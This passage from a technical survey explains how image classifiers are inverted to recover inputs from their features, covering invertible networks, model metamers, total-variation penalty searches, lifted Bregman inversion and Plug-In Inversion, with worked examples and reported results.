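This design reduces accuracy only slightly. The network's error rate on ImageNet was 29.5%, similar to the common classifiers VGG19 (28.7%) and ResNet-18 (30.4%) but higher than the larger ResNet-50 (24.7%).

To sample the preimage, they ran images A and B through the network, combined A's logits with B's leftovers, and mapped the result back through F⁻¹. The resulting picture looks like B, occasionally with coloured artefacts, but has exactly the logits of A, so the network assigns it the same probability as A for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. On MNIST, they could combine the appearance of any digit with the logits of any other. The procedure uses no search or approximation, so failed optimisation cannot explain the result.

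The swapped images are not quite natural, however, because the logits and the leftovers are far from independent. If the two were independent, the swapped images would follow the distribution of real images. A second classifier, trained only on the MNIST leftovers, had an error rate of 0.34%, slightly lower than the 0.39% for the logits themselves. Real digits therefore hardly ever combine the logits of a 3 with the leftovers of a 7.

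Non-invertible networks can have this fault too. ResNet-152, an ordinary ImageNet classifier, has no inverse, so Jacobsen and colleagues used gradient descent to adjust the pixels of one photograph until its 1,000 logits approximately matched those of another. After 3,000 steps, the image still had the content of the first photograph but nearly the same logits as the second, as had happened with the invertible networks.

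Ordinary adversarial examples show that a classifier is too sensitive, because imperceptible changes alter its answer. Swapped images can show either too much or too little sensitivity, depending on the image they are compared with. Suppose a swapped image has the logits of A, a truck, and the content of B, a dog. It looks the same as B but gets a different answer, so the classifier is too sensitive. It also looks different from A but has the same logits, so the classifier is not sensitive enough. The comparison with A matters for inversion because A is the image someone is trying to recover. Given only the truck's logits, a search could return a picture of a dog with a feature distance of zero.

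### Why classifiers leave class information unused

Jacobsen and colleagues trace the fault to cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Their argument uses mutual information, written I(y; z), which measures how much knowing z reduces one's uncertainty about the label y. Because F loses nothing,

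I(y; x) = I(y; z_s) + I(y; z_n | z_s).

The last term is the information the leftovers add about the class once the logits are known. Training with cross-entropy raises the first term on the right. Once the logits predict the training labels well, the last term is close to zero, but the leftovers may still contain a complete second copy of the class information. For example, if fur and shape are each enough to identify a dog, logits that depend on fur alone can give as low a loss as logits that depend on both. This becomes a problem when someone changes the shape but keeps the fur, because logits that depend on fur alone will not change.

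In one experiment, researchers added one pixel to each MNIST training image, in a position that revealed the digit. An ordinary ResNet made no errors on the training images, but it misclassified 73.8% of test images without the pixel, although the digits were as legible as before.

To fix this, they proposed training a second classifier to predict the class from the leftovers, while training the main network to make that prediction fail. They also added a term that encourages the logits and leftovers to be independent. On MNIST this raised the second classifier's error from 0.34% to 27.7% and left the accuracy of the logits unchanged. Swapping leftovers now changed the style of a digit but not which digit it was. In the test with the missing pixel, the invertible network's error fell from 57.1% to 34.7%. These are substantial improvements, but the leftovers still contain a good deal of class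 information, since the second classifier gets 72% of digits right from them when guessing would give 10%. The results for this training method also come from handwritten digits, not photographs.

### Metamers and what people recognise

The swapping experiment concerns only the logits. To find where in a network the unwanted invariances arise, we need to have people judge members of the preimage at every layer. In human vision research, metamers are physically different stimuli that people can't tell apart, such as two mixtures of wavelengths that look the same yellow. *Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems* (Feather, Durango and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea to networks. A model metamer is a synthetic input that produces nearly the same features in a network as a natural input, whether or not people perceive the two as alike. *Model metamers reveal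 divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) reports the largest set of human experiments on them, covering both images and speech.

Feather and colleagues used the basic gradient search on the input, starting from white noise and taking 24,000 steps to reduce the normalised feature distance. They used no regulariser in the main experiments, because a prior would hide the invariances under study. A ReLU passes back no gradient where its input is negative, and noise leaves many units in that state, so they had to set the derivative to 1 throughout the layer they were matching.

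The match is never exact, so researchers need a threshold for how close is close enough. Features of two unrelated photographs may already be correlated, so a high correlation alone proves little. Feather and colleagues therefore measured the similarity between 1,000,000 random pairs of training examples and used the results as a null distribution. They kept a metamer only if its match fell outside this distribution on three measures (two kinds of correlation and a signal-to-noise ratio) and the network gave it the same class as the original. This check could also help in judging other inversions, since a feature distance is hard to interpret without comparing it to the distance between unrelated inputs.

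Participants named what they saw or heard. For images, they chose among 16 object categories, so guessing would succeed one time in 16. For speech, they identified which of 793 words occurred in the middle of a two-second clip. Asking whether two stimuli were identical would have been too strict a test, because a network trained only to recognise objects may reasonably discard details that people can see. Each experiment had about 20 participants.

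Participants generally recognised metamers from early layers easily. Their recognition fell with depth in all ten standard visual networks, to near chance at the last layers, although the networks still classified the same metamers correctly. Most late-layer metamers looked like noise, and participants' answers to them showed no reliable pattern. The result was the same for two networks trained to recognise speech, whose late-layer metamers sounded like noise.

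Feather and colleagues then tested possible causes. They examined four networks trained without class labels to give similar features to different crops of the same picture, and found much the same decline. This suggests that cross-entropy on class labels, which Jacobsen and colleagues blamed, can't be the whole explanation. Training on images with altered textures, which makes networks rely more on shape, did not reduce the decline either.

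Adversarial training made metamers much easier to recognise. It adds small perturbations to the training images, chosen to mislead the network, and trains the network to label the perturbed images correctly. Random perturbations of the same size did not produce a comparable improvement. Late-layer metamers were still less recognisable than natural images, and the 16-way choice makes metamers seem more recognisable than they are, because people can often pick the right category for a badly distorted picture. Across 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation between robustness and metamer recognisability was 0.31, which was not statistically significant. Two modified versions of AlexNet had about the same robustness, but people recognised the metamers of one far more often than those of the other.

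### Invariances that networks do not share

Other networks trained on the same task mostly fail to recognise a standard network's late-layer metamers, so these metamers reflect more than what the task requires. Feather and colleagues tested each network's metamers on all the other networks of the same modality and found that the other networks' accuracy closely tracked human accuracy, with correlations of at least 0.86 for both images and speech. Much of the unwanted invariance is therefore specific to the individual network. Metamers from adversarially trained networks transferred better, which suggests that this training removes some of the network-specific invariances rather than just replacing them with others.

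Matching several networks at once should exclude many of the strange inputs, because a metamer shared by four networks has to lie in all four preimages. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, tried this by switching the search from one network to the next every ten steps. With four convolutional networks, metamers from late layers remained recognisable. Other networks classified them with an average accuracy of about 42%, compared with less than 20% in most of their earlier experiments. Four transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, produced metamers that were neither natural-looking nor recognisable. Adversarially trained transformers produced natural-looking images that other networks often failed to classify as intended, so a realistic appearance does not guarantee that the right content has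 survived. The accuracy figures come from networks rather than human participants. The correlation that Feather and colleagues found makes this a reasonable substitute, but they established it with metamers of single networks.

The improvement comes from the additional networks, each of which contributes further measurements of the original photograph and so narrows the search. It does not show that any one network retains more information than it seemed to. Someone who has the features from only one network can't use the method to recover an unknown image, because computing the other networks' targets requires the image itself.

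Transfer between networks can also be one-sided. If one model outputs both x₁ and x₂, and another outputs only x₁, every metamer of the first is also a metamer of the second, but not vice versa. Ono, Yamashita and colleagues (2026) measured such asymmetries in *Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models*. They studied visual encoding models, which predict a person's brain responses to a picture from the features of a pretrained network. They fitted these models to brain scans of eight people using 80 networks from 15 families, then made 9,000 metamers, each required to preserve the predictions of a whole family. They scored errors on a scale where 0 means identical predictions and 1 is the typical difference between two unrelated images. The average error was 0.087 within the family that generated the metamer and 0.413 in other families.

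Metamers from the VGG family preserved other families' predictions fairly well, but other families' metamers preserved VGG's predictions less well. MobileNet, a family of small networks, showed the reverse pattern. These results suggest but don't establish that VGG's predictions depend on more of the image, as in the example with x₁ and x₂. The families had between 1 and 15 members, and every search stopped after 800 steps, so Ono and colleagues caution that unequal constraints may account for part of the asymmetry.

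Graph neural networks can also have large preimages. These networks label the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations, using the features of each node and its neighbours. In *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) kept the links fixed and searched for new node features that gave the same first-layer features. For one common design on the citation dataset Cora, the new node features had a cosine similarity of only 0.11 to the originals (1 would mean the same direction), but 96% of the nodes kept their labels. Widening the hidden layer reduced the effect, as expected, since a wider layer leaves fewer directions in which the input can change freely. When they varied the links instead, they found no equivalent inputs. They take this as a sign that none exist, but a failed search over links that are either present or absent is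 weak evidence. They also describe the results as a mismatch with human intuition, but they tested no people, and it is unclear what recognising a long list of node features would involve.

### The objection to starting from noise

Most of these metamers began as noise, which may be why many ended up looking like noise. Gradient descent tends to stop at a point in the preimage near where it started, as in the earlier example x₁ + x₂ = 2. With many thousands of free directions, it can match the features while leaving most of the noise in place. We might then learn little from the metamers about the natural images in the same preimage.

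*Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?* (Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues, 2021) measures how much the search method affects whether a network's invariances appear to match human perception. Participants judged whether a reconstruction looked more like the original photograph or the image from which the search started. With no regulariser, they chose the original in 5% of cases for a standard ResNet-50 and 99.5% for an adversarially trained one. A regulariser that favours smooth, natural-looking images raised the standard network's score. One that rewards perceptual distance from the original, as measured by LPIPS, made every network score badly, including the adversarially trained ones. The choice of starting image had no significant effect on the scores, but this is only limited reassurance, because a reconstruction that stays close to its starting image will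 score badly whichever image is used.

Nanda and colleagues conclude that comparisons between networks should use no regulariser. This is a sensible common standard, but it isn't neutral, since the starting point then acts as a prior. Feather and colleagues acknowledge that their search may not sample a preimage evenly. They argue that uneven sampling can't explain the gap between networks and people, though it could distort comparisons between networks. Their argument seems right, because a single unrecognisable metamer is enough to show that the network has an invariance people lack.

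Jacobsen and colleagues computed their swapped images with an exact inverse and started their ResNet-152 search from photographs. Both methods produced pictures with clear but wrong content, so semantic invariance is not an artefact of starting from noise.

In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025) searched only among images that a generator trained on natural pictures can produce. They looked for images that scored about the same as a reference image for a chosen class but differed from it as much as possible at a chosen layer. Maximising the difference in pixels mainly changed brightness and contrast, while doing so in middle and late layers mainly changed texture and pose. These are largely the invariances a designer would want. In tests with 25 people and several other networks, the adversarially trained network's images became harder to recognise when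 the search maximised differences in deep layers, while the standard network's became easier. This narrowed the gap between the two, which complicates the case for adversarial training.

These images are only loosely equivalent to their references. In the pixel-level test, the class score fell by 34% on average, and the search held only that score steady, not a whole layer. The generator would also tend to produce natural-looking pictures whatever network it was attached to.

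The objection's importance depends on the purpose. Noise-like metamers are legitimate evidence for comparing a network with human perception. They matter less for recovering a photograph, because any reasonable prior for photographs gives them almost no probability, however much of the preimage they fill. They show why a search needs a prior, but not how much uncertainty remains once it has one. The remaining uncertainty depends on how many natural images share the same features and how probable each image is, which none of these experiments measured.

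## Searching for an image with norm and total variation penalties

Choosing among the images that share a set of features requires some description of what photographs are like. In 2014 Mahendran and Vedaldi used a crude description, in which pixel values fall in a limited range and neighbouring pixels usually have similar values. Their method turns each property into a penalty, adds both penalties to the feature mismatch, and searches for the image with the lowest total. It works on any differentiable representation, and researchers still use parts of it. *Patch Rebirth* (2025) adds a similar smoothness penalty when inverting vision transformers, and *Hypersolid* (2026) uses one to show how much of an image the model's features retain.

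### The procedure

1. Run the original image through the network up to the chosen layer and record its features Φ₀. (An outsider who has intercepted the features starts from the next step.)
2. Fill a picture x with independent random noise, so that Φ₀ is the only information about the original that enters the search.
3. Compute the features of x and their squared distance from Φ₀, divided by ‖Φ₀‖². Near a good solution this number lies between 0 and 1, whatever the layer.
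4. Add the two penalties to get the total E(x).
5. Move the pixels by gradient descent with momentum: m ← 0.9m − η∇E(x), then x ← x + m. The vector m accumulates recent gradients, so steady trends build up and back-and-forth movements largely cancel.
6. After a few hundred steps, divide the step size η by ten and continue, until the total stops falling.
7. Start again from different noise to obtain another image with nearly the same features.

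The full objective is

E(x) = ‖Φ(sx) − Φ₀‖² / ‖Φ₀‖² + λ₁N(x) + λ₂V(x),

N(x) = Σ |xᵢ|^α,

V(x) = Σ [(x(r, c+1) − x(r, c))² + (x(r+1, c) − x(r, c))²]^(β/2).

N is the norm penalty, V is the total variation penalty, and r and c are a pixel's row and column. For a colour image, both sums also run over the three colour channels. Pixel values are deviations from the mean image that the network's training software subtracts. The constant s is the average Euclidean norm of natural images, so x has a norm of about 1 while the network receives sx, an image with ordinary contrast. The rescaling matters in the first few layers because their biases suit pixel values as large as those in natural images.

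In 2016 Mahendran and Vedaldi published an extended version that adapts the step size to each pixel and runs for 300 steps. On an ordinary processor, the search took a few seconds for early layers and a few minutes for deep ones. To check whether the restarts in step 7 are equally good, they ran the search from 24 different noise images for each of 24 photographs. Except at the strongest penalty setting, the standard deviation of the feature error across starts was about 0.02 or less. The differences between the resulting pictures therefore reflect real ambiguity in the features rather than searches that got stuck. They do not measure all of that ambiguity, because every search began from the same kind of noise and used the same penalties.

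### Limiting the range of pixel values

Mahendran and Vedaldi set α to 6, so doubling a pixel's deviation from the mean multiplies its penalty by 2⁶ = 64, compared with 2² = 4 for the squared norm. Pixels well inside the normal range therefore add almost nothing to the penalty. A squared norm pulls every pixel towards the mean, which lowers the contrast of the whole picture, while the sixth power acts mostly on the few extreme values. As a prior, the sixth power is close to a uniform distribution over the allowed range, except that the density falls steeply at the edges instead of dropping straight to zero.

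The features alone may not keep the pixels in range. In a network with normalisation layers, multiplying the whole image by a constant can leave the output almost unchanged, so the feature mismatch does not stop the contrast from growing. The 2016 version adds a hard limit at twice the typical pixel size. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that many pixels saturated with the hard limit alone, so the soft penalty was still needed. They also changed the penalty to act on the length of each pixel's colour vector, since treating red, green and blue separately might slightly bias the colours.

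### Total variation and its exponent

Along a single row of pixels, total variation with exponent β is the sum of |difference|^β over neighbouring pairs. If the brightness rises from 0 to 1, the total variation is 1 for a single jump, for every β, and 4 × 0.25^β for four equal steps of 0.25.

| Exponent β | One jump | Four equal steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.25 |

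At β = 2, spreading a rise over n steps divides its penalty by n. The penalty therefore blurs every edge until further blurring would increase the feature mismatch by more than it reduces the penalty. Only edges that the features encode precisely stay fairly sharp. At β = 1, a sharp edge and a gradual ramp have the same penalty, so the penalty removes small ripples without blurring edges. At β = 0.5, the sharp edge has a lower penalty than the ramp.

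Most neighbouring pixels in real photographs differ only slightly, with a few large differences at edges. A total variation penalty matches these statistics best when its exponent β is below 1, and poorly when β = 2. Mahendran and Vedaldi still used β = 2 because β = 1 covered their reconstructions with isolated bright or dark spikes.

Their explanation starts from subsampling. Because of strides and pooling, the features may determine the image at scattered positions and leave the pixels in between fairly free. Along any path between two such positions, the penalty at β = 1 depends only on the total change in brightness, not on where it happens. In two dimensions, the penalty for a flat patch that differs in brightness from its surroundings by h is h times the length of its boundary. The penalty for giving one position an unusual value is therefore lowest when the patch is as small as possible.

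A small calculation with the formula for V shows the effect. Let one pixel have the value 1 on a background of 0.

- Left as a spike, it costs 2 + √2 ≈ 3.41 at β = 1 and 4 at β = 2.
- Raising its four nearest neighbours to 0.25, which makes a small mound, costs about 4.70 at β = 1 and 3 at β = 2.

The search keeps spikes in the image when the total variation exponent β is 1 and smooths them out when β is 2. An exponent below 1 describes photographs better but makes the spikes worse. In the 2016 tests, β = 1.5 also removed the spikes but, like β = 2, blurred the image more than β = 1 did.

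At β = 2, the penalty is a squared norm of the image's gradient (its local differences) rather than true total variation, as Mahendran and Vedaldi pointed out in 2016. Baust, Ludwig and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Regularization to Visualize Convolutional Neural Networks*, show that using it amounts to blurring the picture slightly with a Gaussian filter after every step. The squared penalty is also easier to compute, because the derivative of true total variation involves dividing by the size of the local difference. That size is zero wherever the picture is flat, so programmers have to add a small constant or use a more elaborate algorithm.

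### Setting the weights

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ have to put the penalties on the same scale as the mismatch. Mahendran and Vedaldi derive starting values from the range of pixel values. Let the picture have H rows and W columns, and let B be the largest deviation one expects from the mean, usually 128. If most pixels of sx are about B in size, the entries of x are about B/s, and N(x) is roughly HW(B/s)^α. Choosing

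λ₁ = s^α / (HW·B^α)

makes the penalty about 1 for such a picture, which is also the upper end of the normalised mismatch. The same argument for neighbouring differences, with a typical difference of aB, gives

λ₂ = s^β / (HW·(aB)^β).

They suggest a small fraction for a, such as 1%.

The experiments used a λ₁ of 2.16 × 10⁸. For an image of 227 by 227 pixels, the first rule gives this value if s is about 19,000, which corresponds to a typical deviation of about 49 brightness levels. With the same s, β = 2 and a = 1%, the second rule gives a λ₂ of about 4,300. The experiments used 0.5, 5 and 50, so 1% was far too small a guess for the typical difference. The 2016 version assumes 12.3 levels instead of 1.28, which lowers λ₂ to about 47 in the old units, close to the 50 already chosen for deep layers. The formula helps avoid an absurd starting point, but someone still has to try several values.

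The 2016 version also multiplies the mismatch by a single adjustable weight, C, and leaves the penalties fixed. For AlexNet, C falls from 300 in the early layers to 1 in the last ones, so the penalties have much more relative influence in deep layers.

### Results on HOG and AlexNet

Mahendran and Vedaldi first tested their search on HOG (histograms of oriented gradients), a hand-designed image description from 2005 that counts edge directions in small cells. They compared it with HOGgle, an earlier program that had learned to turn HOG features back into pictures, on 100 ImageNet photographs. They measured error as the distance between the features of the reconstruction and those of the original, as a percentage of the average distance between two different photographs in the set. The search had an error of 28.1%, compared with 66.2% for HOGgle, but it took about 60 seconds per image, while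 HOGgle took two or three.

The comparison favours the search somewhat, because the search minimises feature distance directly, while HOGgle learned to predict pixels. The gap is smaller in the 2016 version, which reports error relative to the size of the target features, with 36.6% for the search and 60.1% for HOGgle. HOGgle's developers had also tried a direct search and found it no better than HOGgle. Mahendran and Vedaldi attribute the difference to their penalties and to exact derivatives, which they obtained by rebuilding HOG as a neural network.

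Changing how HOG assigns edge directions reduced the error from 28.1% to 10.7%. DSIFT, a related representation, had almost the same error, 10.9%, but its reconstructions were much more detailed, so similar errors under two representations do not necessarily mean similar images.

They then inverted every layer of their copy of AlexNet for the same number of photographs, using three different weights for the total variation penalty. The table gives the average error for some layers and the weight they judged best.

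| Layer | λ₂ = 0.5 | λ₂ = 5 | λ₂ = 50 | Weight chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 (first convolution) | 10.0% | 20.2% | 40.8% | 0.5 |
| pool1 (first pooling) | 21.9% | 30.3% | 54.1% | 0.5 |
| conv3 | 14.5% | 14.4% | 25.6% | 5 |
| conv5 | 12.6% | 15.4% | 25.7% | 50 |
| pool5 (last pooling) | 16.6% | 15.5% | 19.0% | 50 |
| fc6 (first fully connected) | 12.4% | 14.2% | 18.6% | 50 |
| fc8 (logits) | 5.3% | 5.9% | 8.5% | 50 |

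Raising the weight a hundredfold quadruples the error at conv1, from 10.0% to 40.8%, but adds only about three percentage points at the logits, from 5.3% to 8.5%. The counts given earlier for AlexNet explain most of this difference. The first convolution produces more numbers than the image contains, so few pictures other than the original match its features closely, and smoothing the picture makes the match worse. The 1,000 logits leave more than 99% of the input's dimensions free, so many pictures give the same logits. Some of these are smooth, and the search can move towards them with little increase in error.

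The reconstructions changed gradually with depth: those from the first few layers were nearly exact, and those from the later convolutional layers were still faithful to the photograph but increasingly fuzzy. The fully connected layers gave arrangements of parts similar but not identical to those in the original. Reconstructing a flamingo from the last layers produced several flamingos, or pieces of them, at different positions and sizes. In one reconstruction from VGG-VD, a deeper network that Mahendran and Vedaldi added in 2016, a monkey's eye was about 20% larger than in the photograph.

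### Better matches, worse pictures

For most of the deep layers, the smallest weight on total variation gave the lowest feature error, yet Mahendran and Vedaldi chose the largest. When they lowered the weight much further, the search still matched the features very accurately, but the images had "barely any resemblance to a natural image". This is the experiments' most important result for judging inversions, because ranking reconstructions by feature distance alone would favor images that look like noise.

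Feature distance therefore cannot be used to choose the penalty weight for a deep layer. Mahendran and Vedaldi considered the errors but gave priority to how the reconstructions looked, because they wanted pictures that people could interpret. This is reasonable for visualisation, but it makes the experimenter's own idea of a good picture part of the prior, along with the two penalties.

In 2016 they tested this judgement on 13 people unfamiliar with this line of research. Each saw pairs of reconstructions of the same photograph from the same layer, made with no penalty, a weak one or a strong one, and picked the one whose content was easier to understand. Some penalty was always better than none, and for very deep layers people clearly favoured the strong one. The study did not test whether the content was correct, and an easily understood picture can still be wrong. A separate check offers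 slightly more reassurance about correctness. With a suitable penalty weight, the network gave the reconstruction the same class as the original in more than 80% of cases for most layers. But this check relies on the same network that is being inverted, which also confidently labels many images of static.

Baust and colleagues took one photograph from each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, reconstructed it from a late layer of one classifier with a total variation penalty, and tested whether a second classifier could label the result correctly. DenseNet121 correctly labelled 44.0% of the reconstructions from VGG19, but VGG19 correctly labelled only 5.9% of those from DenseNet121, a newer design. The best of the three methods they compared raised the 5.9% to 10.4%. The two layers are not equivalent, so the gap may partly reflect how much information each retains. Still, a simple penalty that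 gives recognisable pictures from one network may give almost none from another.

### Diagnosing a poor reconstruction

Many faults in a reconstruction can be traced to a particular part of the objective. The first four in this table can be fixed within the method.

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| High-frequency noise or a checkerboard pattern | Too little weight on total variation; strides and pooling put such patterns into the gradient | Raise λ₂ |
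| Isolated spikes | β of 1 or less, with features that constrain only scattered positions | Raise β to 1.5 or 2 |
| Washed-out edges | β of 2, or too much weight on total variation | Lower λ₂, or lower β until spikes appear |
| Saturated pixels | A hard limit on the range without a soft penalty, or a λ₁ that is too small | Add the α-norm penalty or raise λ₁ |
| Repeated or misplaced object parts | The layer responds similarly to a part wherever it appears | Use an earlier layer if its features are available, or a richer prior |

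These diagnoses are not certain. Blurred edges may also mean that the features no longer contain the edge's position. Lowering λ₂ helps to distinguish this from the effect of the penalty. If the edge becomes sharp in the same place from several random starts, the penalty was blurring it. If noise appears instead, the features probably do not determine the edge's position. Randomly shifting the image during the search, which Mahendran and Vedaldi added in 2016, also gives sharper results without another penalty.

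### Lifted Bregman inversion

This method does not guarantee that the search finds the right image, even with nearly perfect features. In *A lifted Bregman formulation for the inversion of deep neural networks*, Wang and Benning (2023) call the earlier work "purely empirical" and propose a version that they prove converges, at least for one layer. Wang and colleagues included it in their general framework in 2025.

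Their method is "lifted" because it treats the output of every hidden layer as an additional unknown. For a network with three layers, the search looks for the input x and the hidden outputs u₁ and u₂ that together minimise

D(y, W₃u₂ + b₃) + D(u₂, W₂u₁ + b₂) + D(u₁, W₁x + b₁) + ρR(x).

Here y is the observed output, R is the penalty on the image, usually total variation with β = 1, and ρ is its weight. Each D measures how far a layer's output is from what its input implies. For a single ReLU unit with output u ≥ 0 and pre-activation z,

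D(u, z) = ½u² + ½max(0, z)² − uz.

This is a Bregman distance, a measure of disagreement built from a convex function. It is zero exactly when u = max(0, z), as the network requires, and its derivative with respect to z is max(0, z) − u.

D helps when a unit is inactive. If the output should be 2 but the pre-activation z is −3, the usual squared mismatch, ½(max(0, z) − 2)², is 2 and doesn't change with small changes in z. Its gradient is therefore zero, and the unit doesn't guide the search. At the same point, D is 8 and its derivative is −2, so gradient descent raises z. The search therefore doesn't need the altered ReLU derivative that Feather and colleagues used for their metamers. D is also convex in z, so with a single layer and a convex penalty, every local minimum is a global one.

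Wang and Benning's theorem covers this single-layer case. Let δ² bound the noise in the output, measured by D at the true input. If ρ shrinks in proportion to δ, then for a ReLU layer the reconstruction error is at most a constant times δ. The proof assumes, roughly, that the regularised search could have produced the true input from some possible output. The error is measured by a Bregman distance derived from R. With total variation, this distance is zero between two pictures that differ only in contrast, so the bound is a weaker guarantee than one on pixel values.

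Another limitation matters more for many-to-one networks. When several inputs give exactly the same output, the theorem's "true" input is the one with the smallest penalty R. The search converges to that input as the noise disappears, even if the network was actually given a different one. The theorem therefore addresses instability, but the choice among these inputs still depends on the prior.

In their first experiment, Wang and Benning passed a 64 by 64 picture of a disc (4,096 pixels) through a random ReLU layer with 512 outputs and added slight noise. They then inverted the layer twice, once with total variation and once by Landweber iteration, which is essentially gradient descent stopped when the mismatch reaches the noise level.

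| Picture | Euclidean norm | Total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Original disc | 28.07 | 128.0 |
| Landweber reconstruction | 6.58 | 707.0 |
| Total variation reconstruction | 25.69 | 114.9 |

The Landweber result matched the output to within the noise but did not look like a disc. When started from zero, the method tends towards the solution with the smallest norm, and the disc has more than four times that norm. The total variation result was a clear disc, only slightly flatter than the original. However, a uniform disc on a plain background is ideal for this penalty, which would work less well on a photograph of grass.

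Convergence has not been proven for more than one layer, because the objective is not jointly convex in its unknowns. In practice the method updates one group of unknowns at a time. In their 2025 experiment, Wang and colleagues inverted a three-layer encoder, reconstructing 28 by 28 MNIST digits from 392 noisy features, half the number of pixels. The results were visibly better than those of the decoder trained together with the encoder. Wang and colleagues chose ρ by looking at the images. In the 2023 tests with varying noise, Wang and Benning chose the weight that gave the best PSNR, but computing PSNR requires the original image.

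Inverting AlexNet would be much harder. Its input holds almost 200 times as many numbers as an MNIST digit, and its logits omit far more information that the prior must supply. Storing the hidden outputs also takes memory, and the formulation does not cover max pooling, although Wang and Benning suggest average pooling as a substitute. Wang and colleagues say that performance on very large networks remains to be explored. For now, the method is best seen as a sound theory of inverting one layer, with encouraging small experiments on a few more.

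### What the two penalties leave out

The norm penalty depends on pixels one at a time, and total variation on each pixel and its immediate neighbours, so neither captures objects or layout. Cutting a 224 by 224 pixel image into quarters and swapping them diagonally leaves the norm penalty unchanged, because the set of pixel values stays the same. Of the 99,904 neighbouring pairs, only the 448 along the two cuts change, which is less than half a percent. A portrait rearranged this way, with the chin above the forehead, is therefore about as probable under this prior as the original. The most probable image is the plain mean image, for which both penalties are zero or close to it.

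This explains the repeated flamingos. If a deep layer gives nearly the same features for one bird and for several scattered pieces, the penalties barely favor the single bird, and the arrangement depends largely on the random starting image. *Feature Space Analysis by Guided Diffusion Model* (2025) attributes the unrealistic pictures from direct pixel searches to the lack of a strong image prior, and uses a pretrained image generator instead.

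The penalties contain no information about particular objects, which is also useful for interpretability research. If a fox appears in the reconstruction, it must have come from the features and the network's weights. Mahendran and Vedaldi make a similar argument about the large green areas in some reconstructions from deep layers. The penalties treat all colour channels alike, so the green probably comes from the network. Smooth and empty areas are less reliable because the penalties can produce them, so a blank background in a reconstruction is not evidence that the original had one. When Mahendran and Vedaldi reconstructed a photograph from only the central 5 by 5 positions of a layer, the penalties flattened the parts of the picture that did not affect those features.

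A simple prior can also work better than a detailed one that is wrong. *Provable Diffusion Posterior Sampling for Bayesian Inversion* (2025) reports a test on deblurring, which means undoing a known blur rather than inverting a network. A standard method that used a generative prior trained on human faces to restore photographs of animals did about as well as total variation on motion blur and worse on a nonlinear blur. The paper's new method, which makes more use of the measurements, still recovered a cat's whiskers with the same prior.

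## Constraining the search without a penalty term

The weights on norm and total variation penalties need retuning for each network, and often for each layer. The alternative is to optimize only the feature mismatch or class score and restrict the search another way. One can transform the image at random before each step, search over something other than pixels, generate the image with an untrained network, or choose a network that is easier to invert. All of these methods still make some members of the preimage easier to reach than others, so they act as priors, although these priors are harder to write down than a penalty.

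### Random transformations

Let t be a small random change to the picture x, such as a shift of a few pixels. The search draws a new t at every step, so it minimises the average loss E[L(t(x))] instead of L(x). Steps towards a pattern that lowers the loss only at one exact position largely cancel, so the patterns that keep growing are those that lower the loss after any of the shifts.

For a linear score, randomly shifting the input during the search has the same average effect as blurring the gradient. For example, if a score w·x on a single row of pixels has weights that alternate between 1 and −1, raising the score produces stripes one pixel wide. If the search shifts the row by zero or one pixel with equal probability, the average gradient is the mean of w and its shifted copy, which is zero, so the stripes never form. If the weights change sign only every four pixels, the same averaging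 leaves three of every four weights unchanged and sets the fourth to zero.

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, call this approach transformation robustness. At each of 2,560 steps they shift the image by up to 16 pixels, rescale it by up to 5%, rotate it by up to 5 degrees and shift it again by up to 8 pixels. They report that even small transformations are very effective. Baust and colleagues saw no significant improvement from shifts and multiple scales, perhaps because their search already smoothed the image after every step.

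The method assumes that the target should stay the same when the picture shifts. This is reasonable for a class score but wrong for an early layer that records exact positions. No single picture can match that layer's features after every shift, so the search produces a blurred compromise. Shifts should therefore be small when inverting features, and smaller for earlier layers.

### Plug-In Inversion

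Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *Plug-In Inversion*, build a complete method from such transformations. It looks for an image of a chosen class rather than for the original behind a set of features. For a 224 by 224 picture, it works as follows:

1. Start with a 28 by 28 patch of noise.
2. Enlarge the patch to 42 by 42 and surround it with fresh noise to make 56 by 56.
3. Take 400 gradient steps on the class loss. At each step, shift the patch at random and average the loss over up to 32 copies with different random colours.
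4. Enlarge and pad again, adding 28 pixels to the width each time, until the seventh stage reaches 224 by 224.

ColorShift, the colour change, replaces each colour channel x with σx − μ, where σ lies between about 0.37 and 2.7 and μ between −1 and 1. Growing the picture outwards keeps the main object near the centre. Otherwise, parts of it scatter to the edges, because the network responds to them wherever they are. Enlarging the picture in stages settles the overall layout before the details.

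Without ColorShift, a low weight on total variation gave noisy images and a high one gave blurry images. With ColorShift, the weight hardly mattered, and the search worked even with no penalty. Ghiasi and colleagues showed this on an adversarially trained ResNet-50, which is easier to invert than a standard one. They then tuned the method on a single standard ResNet-50 and used the same settings on dozens of other networks, which is better evidence that it needs little tuning.

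Ghiasi and colleagues' most useful tests are on vision transformers and networks built from fully connected layers. These have no batch normalisation layers, so methods that match stored feature statistics, the subject of the next section, don't apply to them. Ghiasi and colleagues made one image for each ImageNet class and used a range of other classifiers to label the images. They compared their method with DeepDream, which here means a search with squared-norm and total variation penalties.

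| Network inverted | Method | Correct label | Correct label in top five | Inception score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT B-32 (transformer) | Plug-In Inversion | 77.0% | 89.5% | 28.2 |
| ViT B-32 (transformer) | DeepDream | 35.2% | 49.6% | 2.7 |
| ResMLP 36 (fully connected) | Plug-In Inversion | 49.2% | 62.0% | 6.8 |
| ResMLP 36 (fully connected) | DeepDream | 51.3% | 61.3% | 3.3 |

The Inception score is higher when a fixed classifier labels the images confidently and the labels vary across the set. Plug-In Inversion did far better than DeepDream on the transformer. The two were about equal on ResMLP, where most classifiers did better on Plug-In Inversion's images but a few did much better on DeepDream's. The size of the gap also depends on how well DeepDream's penalty weights suited each network.

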